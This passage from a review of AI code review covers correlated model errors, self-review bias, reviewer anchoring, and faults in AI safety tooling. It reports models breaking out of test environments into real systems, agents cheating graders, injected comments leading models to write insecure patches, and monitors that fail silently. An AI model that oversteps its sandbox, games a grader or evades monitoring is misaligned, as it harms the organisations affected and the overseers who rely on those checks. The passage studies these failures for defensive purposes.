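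Using models from different companies barely helped. The correlation was about 0.44 between models from the same company and 0.39 between models from different ones. The most closely correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike and lowered the effective number of votes to 1.94.

Some of the supposed errors were probably reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, but the effective number was still only 2.67 on the pairs where at least 80% of the people agreed. Kohli got a similar figure, 1.99, when the models had to choose the better of two answers to a prompt. He warns that the correlation may be different for code review.

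The formula also describes judges who vote, but a code review team can investigate a bug that only one reviewer reports. In the example with easy and hard bugs, the correlation between two similar reviewers' misses is 0.16/0.25, or 0.64. By the formula, two such reviewers are worth 1.2 votes and five are worth 1.4. But if someone checks every report, going from two reviewers to five reduces the share of missed bugs from 41% to 30%.

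#### A difference in design

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested whether judges with very different designs make different mistakes. It compared ordinary language models with Jev, a cheaper model that returns only a probability for each permitted answer. All the models graded texts such as essays and chatbot replies against written criteria.

The language models gave the same wrong verdict as Jev in 96.0% of the cases where Jev was most confident but wrong, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors had been independent. Passing Jev's uncertain verdicts to a language model saved money, but it improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge. Some of the human labels may have been wrong, but the result is still a reason for caution about having a cheap first reviewer pass difficult cases to a more expensive one,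 because the second helps only if it is right where the first is wrong.

People and AI agents find some of the same bugs hard to catch, since every model Yang and colleagues tested did worse on bugs that human reviewers had missed.

### What a different model adds to a review

Cross-model review is supposed to help because a second model may catch errors that the first can't detect in its own work. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested this directly on material like that in *More Rounds, More Noise*. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 texts, ten of them code and the rest technical tutorials and presentation scripts, and planted five errors in each.

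The main comparison paired a review by Claude in a fresh session with a review by GPT-5.4. All reviewers received the same prompt and saw only the text. One GPT-5.4 review failed, so the comparison with two GPT-5.4 reviews covers 29 texts.

| Two reviews by | Errors found | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and Claude | 64 of 150 | 42.7% |
| Claude and GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 | 56.7% |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 | 76 of 145 | 52.4% |
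| Claude and GPT-5.4, same 29 texts | 82 of 145 | 56.6% |

The mixed pair found 14 percentage points more of the errors than the two Claude reviews (95% confidence interval about 7 to 22 points). But a single GPT-5.4 review found 64 errors, as many as the two Claude reviews together. Against two GPT-5.4 reviews, the mixed pair's lead was only 4 points and not statistically significant. Most of the gain may therefore have come from using a stronger reviewer. Song also tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, which on its own scored no higher than a fresh Claude review.

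The overlap figures give some support to the idea that models have different weaknesses. Song divided the number of errors that both reviews found by the number that at least one of them found. On average, this was 52% for two Claude reviews, 59% for two GPT-5.4 reviews, and 46% for a Claude review and a GPT-5.4 review. The differences are modest, and overlap can also be low because one reviewer finds fewer errors.

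The two models' misses were still correlated. In the main comparison, Claude missed 94 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 missed 86. Both models missed 65 of the same errors, or 43%, compared with the 36% expected if their misses had been independent.

#### Problems with the data

Song's comparison with Claude is less reliable than it looks because the Claude sessions left no raw output. Another Claude session had copied their findings into files. In one run of reviews, 92% of the descriptions appeared word for word in the script that created the files. Song excluded that run and describes the remaining Claude records as unverified.

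A program matched findings to planted errors, partly by comparing keywords, and nobody checked its results by hand. The planted errors had Korean descriptions, but 20 of the 30 Claude reviews in the main comparison were in English, so the program may have missed some errors that Claude found. The three sets of Claude reviews varied widely, finding 56, 37 and 29 errors. GPT-5.4 ran in a tool that could read files in its working directory. Song has no record of which directory that was, but found no sign that the model had seen the answers.

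The advantage may also be smaller for code. On the code alone, Claude's F1 was 40.7% and GPT-5.4's was 29.8% with the same prompt, or 37.2% when GPT-5.4 also saw the original request. GPT-5.4 did much better on the tutorials. Song did not test these differences for significance, but they suggest that the tutorials account for much of the headline figure.

Yang and colleagues found that merging three reviews by different models caught slightly fewer real bugs than merging three by the same model. This is compatible with Song's result, because a mixed group can do worse if the other models are weaker. A team considering cross-model review should therefore compare it with two reviews by its best model, as well as with two by the model that wrote the code.

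### When a model reviews its own code

A coding agent can review its own work in response to one more prompt in the same conversation. This is simple, and it takes less compute than a new review because the model can reuse its earlier processing of the code. But a model that has just written some code tends to review it too leniently.

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) measured this with ten models in *Self-Attribution Bias*. In one test, a model wrote a patch for a real software issue and then rated its correctness, and the project's tests showed whether the patch worked. The model gave its rating either in the same response as the patch or in answer to a follow-up question. In the baseline, the model saw the patch in a new conversation, presented as if a user had sent it.

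In the baseline, a randomly chosen correct patch had a 99% chance of getting a better rating than a randomly chosen faulty one. That chance fell to 92% with a follow-up question and to 89% with a rating in the same response. The ratings had improved mainly for the faulty patches.

Khullar and colleagues found the same bias in judgements of risk. They got models to write insecure patches by hiding instructions in code comments, then asked the models whether to approve those patches. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve an insecure patch when reviewing its own work in the same conversation. In another test, a model that had sent confidential documents to an outsider sometimes rated the action 0 out of 10 for risk, though it had rated the same action 9 or 10 in a new conversation. Letting one of the models reason at greater length didn't consistently reduce the bias.

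The bias seems to come more from the structure of the conversation than from the model's belief about who wrote the code. In a new conversation, telling the model that it had written the patch, rather than that another model had, usually changed the average rating by no more than half a point on the ten-point scale. A team therefore needs to move the code into a new conversation, but doesn't need to hide who wrote it.

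The effect was much weaker, and often absent, when Khullar and colleagues placed another model's code in the conversation as if the reviewing model had written it. This makes the bias easy to overlook. In the correctness test, a self-reviewing model scored 99% on another model's patches but lower on its own. A benchmark of changes written by people, such as CRBugBench, would probably not reveal the bias either. To measure it, a team has to let the model write the code and then review it.

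#### What a fresh context can't fix

Fresh-context review removes one cause of leniency, but it doesn't add to the model's knowledge. If the model made a mistake about how a library function works when it wrote the code, it will probably repeat the mistake in review, whereas a different model might not. In terms of the formula, a fresh context can lower the miss rate for the model's own bugs, but two fresh reviews by the same model will still tend to miss the same bugs.

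A fresh reviewer may also help little when the task is to find specific errors. In Song's experiment, Claude had an F1 of 28.6% when it reviewed the text in a fresh session and 27.1% when it reviewed it in the conversation where it had written it. The difference was not significant, but the fresh reviewer also had less information because it did not see the original request. Claude had planted the errors in separate sessions rather than making them while writing the text, which may have made the bias weaker than it would be with a model's own bugs.

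A second review in the same conversation did clearly worse, with an F1 of 21.7%. Starting a new conversation is a sensible default because it takes little effort and avoids a bias that Khullar and colleagues demonstrated in several settings, though we don't know how many more bugs it finds.

### Estimating how many bugs are left

A team can also use the overlap between the bugs two reviewers find to estimate how many bugs both reviewers missed. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some fish, tag them and put them back, then later make a second catch. If half of the second catch has tags, the first catch probably contained about half of the fish in the lake.

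For bugs, the estimate is

total bugs ≈ (found by the first reviewer × found by the second) / found by both.

Suppose the first reviewer finds 20 bugs and the second finds 15, with 10 in common. The second reviewer found half of the first one's bugs, so we might guess that its 15 bugs are half of all the bugs, which makes 30 in total. Together the reviewers have found 25, so about 5 should be left.

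This estimate works if the two reviewers' misses are independent. If both tend to find the easy bugs, their findings overlap more and the estimate is too low. Suppose a project has 50 easy bugs and 50 hard ones, and each reviewer has a 10% chance of missing any easy bug and a 90% chance of missing any hard one. On average, each finds 50 bugs, 41 of which the other also finds, so together they find 59. The formula gives a total of 50 × 50 / 41, or about 61, which would leave about 2 bugs unfound when there are really 41.

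The same thing happens with real reviewers. In Song's main comparison, Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, including 35 that both found. From these counts, the formula estimates a total of about 102 errors. The two reviews together had found 85, so 17 should have remained, but 65 of the planted errors were still undiscovered. The formula in effect assumes that GPT-5.4 finds the same share of the errors Claude caught as of the errors Claude missed, but those shares were 63% and 31%.

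Two reviewers with different weaknesses can instead make the estimate too high. In Program 2 of the railway experiment, the average results for two checkers would give an estimate of about 9 faults left in every 100, when the real number was 25. For one checker and one tester, the formula would give about 33, when the real number was 18. An estimate that is too high leads to some unnecessary checking, which is usually better than releasing the software too early.

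False alarms also raise the estimate, because two reviewers rarely report the same false bug. A team should therefore confirm each report before counting it and decide carefully whether two comments describe the same bug. When the numbers are small, one such decision can change the result a lot. If the reviewers in the first example had 8 bugs in common instead of 10, the estimated number of bugs left would rise from 5 to more than 10.

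When the two reviewers are similar, as two runs of the same model are, the estimate is safest to use as a rough minimum. If it suggests that many bugs are left, the team has good reason to keep looking. An estimate of almost none is much less informative, because it would be the same even if the project contained another 20 bugs that neither reviewer could ever find.

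## How people act on an AI critic's findings

An AI critic that finds a serious bug prevents harm only if someone believes the finding and fixes the code. That person also has to keep looking for bugs the critic missed. Developers seem to accept an AI's findings quite readily, but reading the findings first may make people search less widely on their own.

### An experiment with and without an AI review

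Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, asked 29 developers to review programs in Java or Python. All but one were working professionals, and they averaged 11 years of programming experience. The researchers had planted 48 faults in 12 programs of 75 to 528 lines. Most of the faults, such as duplicated code, made the programs harder to maintain, and the rest made them work incorrectly.

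Each developer reviewed up to three programs, each under a different condition. They reviewed one without help. For another, they started from a review by GPT-4, prompted with a one-sentence request for a detailed review, and could keep, change or delete its comments and add their own. For the remaining program, they started from a review that named every planted fault and nothing else. The researchers had written this review themselves but told the developers that a machine had generated it.

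The analysis covered 72 reviews, 24 of each kind.

| | Unaided | With GPT-4's review | With the complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues reported (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted faults found | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | Usually 100% |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Minutes per review (median) | 37 | 42 | 50 |
| Confidence out of 5 (average) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

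Developers who reviewed code with GPT-4's help kept 89% of its points on average. Their reviews listed about 50% more issues than unaided reviews, but no more of the planted faults. Two outside developers rated the issues from 1 (minor) to 3 (serious). The planted faults averaged 2.2 and the extra issues from GPT-4 averaged 1.6, so most of what the AI added was minor. GPT-4 missed one serious fault that made a number converter use base 8 instead of base 16 for hexadecimal numbers.

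GPT-4's reviews already included 42% of the planted faults on average. If the developers had searched as well as they did unaided and missed different faults from GPT-4, the combined total would have been about 70%. Some overlap in missed faults is normal, but these developers added hardly any planted faults to the AI's list. They also commented on fewer different lines than unaided reviewers did. Tufano and colleagues conclude that people concentrated on the places the AI had flagged, an effect known as anchoring.

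The AI reviews did not save time either. Even the complete review took time to read and check against the code, and the differences in time and confidence were not statistically significant.

The experiment was too small to show whether GPT-4's review helped reviewers find the planted faults. The 95% confidence interval for its effect on the odds of finding one ranges from halving them to doubling them.

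### Whether a better critic would change the result

AI critics have improved a great deal since GPT-4 came out in 2023. In Yang and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 5 found almost two-thirds of the bugs that human reviewers had let through. The complete review gives some idea of what a strong critic could do, and developers who received it kept nearly all of its points. GPT-4's failure to name the serious faults was therefore probably a bigger problem than people's unwillingness to believe it.

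However, the complete review contained only about four comments, all of them correct. A real critic mixes its best findings with trivial and false ones, and a tired reviewer may delete useful comments by mistake. Yang and colleagues scored the agents' findings without involving a developer, so their detection rates are an upper limit on what a team would fix in response. Tufano and colleagues' experiment needs to be repeated with a 2026 model to show how much of the improvement reaches the code.

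Anchoring may also depend on what reviewers see. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Primers or Reminders?* (Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli, 2020), 85 developers reviewed a change with or without an existing comment about one bug. Contrary to the researchers' expectation, the comment didn't distract reviewers from other kinds of bug. When the comment was about a kind of bug that reviewers rarely check for (a missing value passed to a function), they became more likely to find another bug of that kind.

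The results may differ because GPT-4's long list looked like a finished review, while a single comment from a colleague doesn't. People who start from a long list may see their job as editing it. OpenAI's contractors did much the same with CriticGPT's comments, keeping or deleting them more often than adding their own.

### What happened at one company

Cihan, Haratian and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Code Review In Practice*, studied an AI reviewer, also running on GPT-4, in daily use at Beko, a home appliance maker. They analysed 4,335 pull requests from three projects, including 1,568 from after the AI reviewer was introduced. On those 1,568, the AI left an average of 3.65 comments per pull request, while human reviewers left about 0.3.

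A company required developers to label each comment before they could merge their code. Of 1,408 labelled comments, developers marked 73.8% as resolved, meaning they had made the suggested change. They marked 21.3% as "won't fix", for comments that were faulty or impossible to implement, and declined the rest for other reasons. The share resolved ranged from 55% in one project to 90% in another.

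Developers complained about comments on code outside the task and comments that reported nonexistent mistakes. They also disliked getting a new review after every fix, because the later comments were often redundant. Some comments arrived after the author had merged the change, when nobody was likely to read them.

The 73.8% may be too high, since an author who wants to merge can mark a finding "resolved" without acting on it. It also doesn't measure how many of the changes fixed a bug. In a survey of 22 developers, 14 reported a minor improvement in code quality.

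Pull requests took longer to close overall, but the projects differed.

| Project | Time to close, before | Time to close, after | Human comments per pull request, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 h 48 min | 4 h 38 min | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 6 h 6 min | 3 h 7 min | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 20 h 22 min | 30 h 51 min | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| All three | 5 h 52 min | 8 h 20 min | 0.31 | 0.28 |

Authors may have spent the longer wait fixing real problems, so it isn't necessarily bad. The study compared two periods rather than randomly assigned groups, so holidays or harder tasks could also explain part of the change.

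Project 2 was the only project that got faster, and its human reviewers nearly stopped commenting. Perhaps the AI had already raised everything they would have said, or perhaps they had stopped looking, which would be a serious problem. Comment counts can't show which explanation is right.

Another AI reviewer sped up review. *DeputyDev* (2025) describes an experiment that the tool's developers ran with over 200 engineers. According to *Intuition to Evidence* (2025), the average review took 23% less time, and the time per line of code fell by 40%. Faster review is an improvement only if people still catch the serious bugs.

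The way a critic presents its findings also seems to affect whether people act on them. Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, examined more than 22,000 comments by 16 AI review tools on GitHub. Developers were more likely to change their code after comments that were short, included a code snippet, or came from a review someone had started manually. The last pattern may have little to do with the comments themselves, since people who ask for a review are probably more willing to act on it.

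### Review workload in 2026

Reviewers now have more code to get through. *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that…* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey in which LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, questioned 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and benefits from the message that human reviewers can't keep up.

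In the survey, 45% of respondents named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Two-thirds said pull requests had grown. Since adopting AI, 38% said review had slowed, while 25% said it had sped up. Although 82% said developers still read most or all AI-written code before merging it, 58% said they understood what a change was for but not every detail. Another 11% mostly checked that the code ran and passed its tests.

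Of the respondents, 47% said their organisations relied on AI agents to review code that the same agents had written. Starting a new conversation for the review would reduce the leniency that Khullar and colleagues measured, but not the risk that an agent repeats its misunderstandings.

A larger survey supports the same conclusion, although most of its authors work at Microsoft, whose subsidiary GitHub also sells AI code review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company in July and August. Of those who could compare, 56% found it harder to keep up with reviews than before AI-assisted coding, and 22% found it easier. Similarly, 47% said their reviews now fell short of the thoroughness they wanted more often, while 19% said this happened less often.

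Most of these developers thought AI had made their reviews better and faster. Yet those who used AI for review reported slightly more trouble keeping up than those who didn't. Overloaded reviewers may be more likely to turn to AI, so this doesn't show that the tools fail. But it gives a team little reason to expect an AI reviewer alone to clear its backlog.

Some teams respond to the load by merging code without reviewing it. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) cites data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, another company with a product to sell. As teams adopted more AI, the number of pull requests merged without any review rose by 31%.

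Reviewers may also become less careful with practice. Yu, Jia and colleagues (*Habituation at the Gate*, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests by AI agents in 2025. Their approval rate rose from 28% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42% in the last, and their comments per review fell by 22%. Approvals of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over roughly the same months.

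Yu and colleagues think that reviewers got used to approving agents' code and inspected it less. The fall in comments is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because an approval usually needs fewer comments than a request for changes. The agents also improved during 2025, so more of their code may have deserved approval. The study had no measure of code quality that could distinguish between these explanations.

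### Wrong findings and clean reports

A reviewer who trusts a critic too much may accept a false finding and change code that was correct. One developer told Newman and colleagues about changes made in response to AI comments that looked reasonable but made no sense. The changes introduced new problems. In their survey, 35% of respondents said AI comments were inaccurate at least half the time. Although 89% said they had checked whether AI comments were valid or relevant, the survey can't show how well they did so.

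The opposite error is to treat a report with no findings as proof that the code is safe. In Tufano and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 reviewed a Python stopwatch program with four planted faults and raised no issues. A developer at Beko worried that reviewers would assume that "if any other issue exists, the bot would have written it". In Newman and colleagues' survey, 46% of respondents worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI.

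Suppose a set of changes contains 100 serious bugs, and a reviewer working alone would find 60. A critic finds 70, and the reviewer accepts all 70 findings. If the reviewer still reads carefully and finds 12 of the other 30, the two together find 82. If the reviewer skims and finds only 3 more, they find 73. That is still more than the 60 the reviewer would find alone, but they miss 27 bugs instead of 18.

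With a weaker critic, skimming can do more harm than the critic does good. If the critic finds 40 of 100 bugs and the skimming reviewer finds 6 of the other 60, the total is 46, fewer than the reviewer would have found alone. Better critics make this outcome less likely but skimming more tempting.

False findings are easier to guard against than missed bugs, because a reviewer can ask for a test that shows a reported bug, but a clean report leaves nothing to test. In the LeadDev survey, 74% said that a person always or usually verifies what an AI reviewer flags, but this doesn't catch the bugs it misses. Only 22% said their organisations tracked defects that reached production. Most of the other organisations would struggle to tell whether they were trusting clean reports too much.

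People trust a critic more when it rarely raises false alarms, so they are more likely to assume the code is sound when the critic reports nothing. Frequent false alarms make that assumption less likely, but people learn to ignore the critic's findings. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 45% of respondents said that authors left AI comments without any response at least half the time.

### When to show the critic's report

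Tufano and colleagues recommend that reviewers read the code themselves before seeing the AI's review. Reviewers would then search the whole change before the AI could direct their attention to particular lines. This is a sensible response to anchoring, but the experiment compared only reviewers who started from an AI review with reviewers who had none, so it did not test this order. As the researchers acknowledge, reading first would not save time, so a team under pressure may soon abandon it.

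In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues, 2025), ten employees of the software company WirelessCar each reviewed two pull requests. For one, the AI first gave them a summary and possible concerns. For the other, it only answered their questions. They generally preferred to have the summary first, especially for large or unfamiliar changes. The study did not measure how many bugs they found.

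As a compromise, a team could have the AI explain what the change does before the review, but show its list of suspected bugs only after the reviewer has submitted comments. The explanation would help the reviewer understand unfamiliar code, and the reviewer would still search for bugs independently. The explanation could still mislead the reviewer if the AI had misunderstood the code.

The critic can also report to the author before a colleague sees the change. When Newman and colleagues asked developers which changes to their review process had helped most, the most common answer was self-review before submission, either by hand or with an AI tool. This is the developers' opinion rather than a measured effect. An author who sees the critic's findings first can use their knowledge of the code to deal with false alarms without taking up a reviewer's time.

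The drawback is that every change then reaches the reviewer with a nearly clean report. A team that works this way could hide the critic's result until the reviewer has commented. It could also occasionally slip a change with a known bug past the critic to see whether the reviewer still catches it, as long as someone makes sure the change can't be merged.

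## Adversarial review of AI safety tooling

Planting a known bug in code is one way to test whether a reviewer is still paying attention. Safety tooling, the software people use to test, monitor or restrain AI systems, needs this kind of check more than most software because many of its bugs cause no visible trouble. It includes graders, which score a model's answers; monitors, which track what a model does; and sandboxes, which are meant to keep a model away from real systems.

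### Why nobody notices

Suppose a monitor gives each of an AI agent's actions a risk score from 0 to 1 and raises an alarm above 0.8. If a programmer types 0.08 by mistake, the team gets far too many alarms and fixes the threshold the same day. If the programmer types 8, the monitor never raises an alarm, and its log looks the same as if the agent had done nothing risky.

Even someone who suspects a fault in a monitor may wait a long time for evidence. If a working monitor raises an alarm once a month on average, at random times, there is a 37% chance of no alarms in a given month and a 5% chance of none in three months. The team would need about three months without an alarm to be fairly confident that something was wrong. It could detect the fault within a day by sending the monitor a made-up example of bad behaviour every morning.

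A broken grader can still return scores that look reasonable. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 100 of 1,000 test questions. The grader times out on 50 of the longest answers, 40 of which are harmful, and counts them all as safe. The team sees a harmful-answer rate of 6% instead of 10% and can't tell from that figure alone that the grader failed.

Most software has users who complain when it fails. But the people who read a grader's scores are often the ones who built the model, and they have little reason to question a result they were hoping for. Collections of escaped bugs such as CRBugBench probably include few bugs that produce welcome results, so a critic that does well on these collections might still do badly when reviewing a monitor's code.

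### Test environments with internet access

In 2026, Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests that should have kept them offline. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the tests as capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve secret information. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the partner that built the environments.

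Neither company knew this until late July, although the earliest of the three incidents dated from April. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed the break-ins either. Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its models had escaped from a test environment. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found six in which a model had entered a real system.

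Spot checks would probably have missed them, since someone who read 1,000 of those transcripts at random would have had about a 4% chance of coming across any of the six. Trying to open a web page from inside each test environment could have revealed the open connection before the first run. Anthropic lists three measures that could have helped, among others: validating every path to the internet in advance, watching the logs live, and reviewing transcripts more thoroughly.

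A reviewer reading the code might also have missed the fault, since it came from a mistaken belief about how two companies' systems fitted together. An adversarial critic would have had a better chance if it had been asked to disprove the claim "there is no internet access".

In September, Anthropic reported that its first scan for incidents, which relied on AI agents to search the files, had missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff found them in August while assembling material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. The transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January.

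Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found the four known incidents and no others as severe. That is some evidence that the search works, but four cases are a small test, because a search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time.

Anthropic also changed its account of the cause. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, largely because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. After a closer analysis, it concluded that the models had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their task recklessly.

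Anthropic's pre-release tests had not warned of misbehaviour this severe. It had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its scope. Checking the existing tests for bugs would not have fixed that, because the necessary test did not exist. Zhou and colleagues' hostile AI reviewers had the same difficulty as human reviewers in noticing what was missing.

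### Tests that rejected correct solutions

Qiu and Gill tested their reviewer and critic on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 GitHub issues that measures coding ability rather than safety. But OpenAI tracks such abilities under its framework for managing severe risks from its models, so a faulty score could mislead people about how capable a model is.

To create SWE-bench Verified in 2024, OpenAI had three experts independently examine each of 1,699 candidate problems and removed the ones with faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a later audit of 138 problems that one of its models did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers examined each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems.

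OpenAI picked these problems because a model kept failing them, so the percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But it does mean at least 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, are faulty. If those were all impossible to solve, no model could score above about 84%. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the faults may explain part of the slowdown.

The most common fault was a test that accepted only one way of writing the solution. In a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests load a function called "get_annotation". The task description never mentions that name, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. Other tests check for work the description doesn't ask for. One task from the mathematics library SymPy describes a single bug, but its tests also cover two others that the original author fixed at the same time.

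An expert who reads such a test beside the original fix will probably find it reasonable, because the two match. To see the problem, they have to imagine a different correct solution. A critic could find the problem more reliably if asked to write a correct solution that the test rejects, or a wrong one that the test accepts.

The second kind of attack matters because OpenAI's audit was unlikely to reveal tests that are too lenient. The audit looked at problems that a model kept failing, and a lenient test marks a model's failures as successes. Leniency is usually the more dangerous error for a safety grader.

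Suspiciously good results can also be a sign that a benchmark is flawed. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the task description didn't call for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. OpenAI concluded that models had seen some of the problems and solutions in training, and stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

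OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, where leading models' pass rate on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It has since audited that benchmark too, this time with an automated pipeline that reviewed models' attempts and failures and flagged likely faults in the tasks.

### Training code that exposed a model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they act, and monitors check it for signs of trouble. If training rewards reasoning for looking good, it may become a less faithful record of how the model decides. Developers therefore try to hide it from the graders that set the model's reward.

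That separation has failed more than once. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, describes two cases that Anthropic disclosed. In one, the training code exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's chains of thought to the reward function. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time. An earlier error had exposed far fewer chains of thought in Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. Redwood argues that Anthropic should have reworked its development process after finding the earlier error.

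OpenAI made a similar mistake when it accidentally graded the chain of thought in training several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, despite its policy against doing so. It found the error with a new automated system. Redwood Research's outside review, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences.

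These bugs don't stop a training run, and they can be hard to see in a diff. A line that passes "the transcript" to a grader is dangerous if the transcript includes the reasoning, and another file may determine whether it does. A critic could test for this by putting a unique word in the reasoning and checking whether it reaches the grader.

Other safeguards have lapsed. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report of that name, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier that it had previously missed, and revised its past assessment of risks from known chemical and biological weapons as a result. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's report also covers a case in which unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring.

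### Evaluations and training methods built by AI

AI agents now help build safety tooling, which gives reviewers more to check. In 2025, Anthropic built an agent that designs, writes, runs and analyses tests for a behaviour that a researcher specifies, such as telling users what they want to hear. The researchers checked a test by running it on models in which they had implanted the behaviour and on models without it. The test passed if its results differed between the two groups, which showed that it was measuring the specified behaviour. The agent's tests passed in 88% of runs.

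The failures were mostly tests for subtle or rare behaviours. If a team used 50 such tests without checking them, about six might not work, and those would probably be for the behaviours people are least likely to notice in other ways. The researchers also warn that implanted behaviours may not resemble those that arise on their own.

Another of Anthropic's agents investigates a model to find a hidden goal. A single copy succeeded 13% of the time, partly because it fixated on its first ideas. Running many copies and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Extra agents helped much more here than in Yang and colleagues' tests of code review. However, the single agent and the many copies did not have equal budgets, and the researchers tested the agent on the same task they had used to develop it.

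In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, went a step further. Their agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, invented ways to train smaller models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception. Each agent proposed a method, trained a model with it for about 30 minutes and got back a score, then tried again for up to 48 hours. The agents produced training methods, not evaluations or monitors, but the researchers' checks would suit those as well:

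1. Before training, the agent had to write a short paper on its method. The system froze the text so that the agent couldn't change its story after seeing the result.
2. One AI monitor read the code and looked for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on benchmark data. Another rejected the method if the code differed materially from the paper.
3. Approval applied only to that exact code, so any edit required a new one.
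4. A separate program scored the trained model and disqualified methods that damaged its general abilities. The agents never saw the test questions.
5. The researchers also used a benchmark that the agents didn't know existed, as well as simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.
6. After each run, a monitor searched the agents' records for cheating, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed in full any record it flagged.

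The last step confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 records, or 2.4%. In 26 of the 39, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. Only one of the 39 methods reached the top three for its behaviour, and the researchers reported none of them as a best method.

The 2.4% is a minimum because it counts only what the monitors caught. The monitor that approved the code and the final reviewer of suspected cheating used the same model as the agents, so they may have shared some of the agents' blind spots. Chen and colleagues say their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that agents that tried harder could be more difficult to catch.

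This kind of search also makes a grader's faults more harmful. Suppose 150 methods are equally good and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest score will be about 5 points too high on average. A systematic fault in the grader is worse, because the agents can see which methods score well and build on them. They may end up exploiting the fault to raise scores instead of improving the model's behaviour. Hidden benchmarks protect against this only if they don't contain the same fault.

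The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers paid human experts $150 an hour. At those prices, teams will probably produce methods and tests faster than people can check them, as has already happened with ordinary code.

### Outside critics

A developer can also let outsiders attack its whole argument that a system is safe. In October, for example, METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's assessment of the risk that misaligned models would cause catastrophic harm.

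According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic raised its rating of that risk from "very low" to "low". Even the higher rating is reassuring only if Anthropic's methods would have revealed a serious risk, just as a monitor that raises no alerts is reassuring only if it still works.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Still, they had far less independence than NASA's verification teams, which choose what to examine. Critics who see only a report can find weak arguments in it, but they can't find faults its writers don't know about. For example, nobody could have discovered the open internet connection by reading what Anthropic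 had written before July.

METR had more access for its next review. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from automated research was low, but thought the models might already have crossed one of Anthropic's early-warning thresholds. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted information.

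Outside criticism can also change the document under review. In May, METR (2026) published its original review of a section of Anthropic's February report, together with an updated version. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report in line with the updated review.

The performance of these critics is hard to measure because a claim such as "the risk is low" has no known correct answer to check against. Their main effect may also come before they find anything. Anthropic discovered the fourth break-in, which its own scan had missed, while preparing files for an outside investigation by METR.

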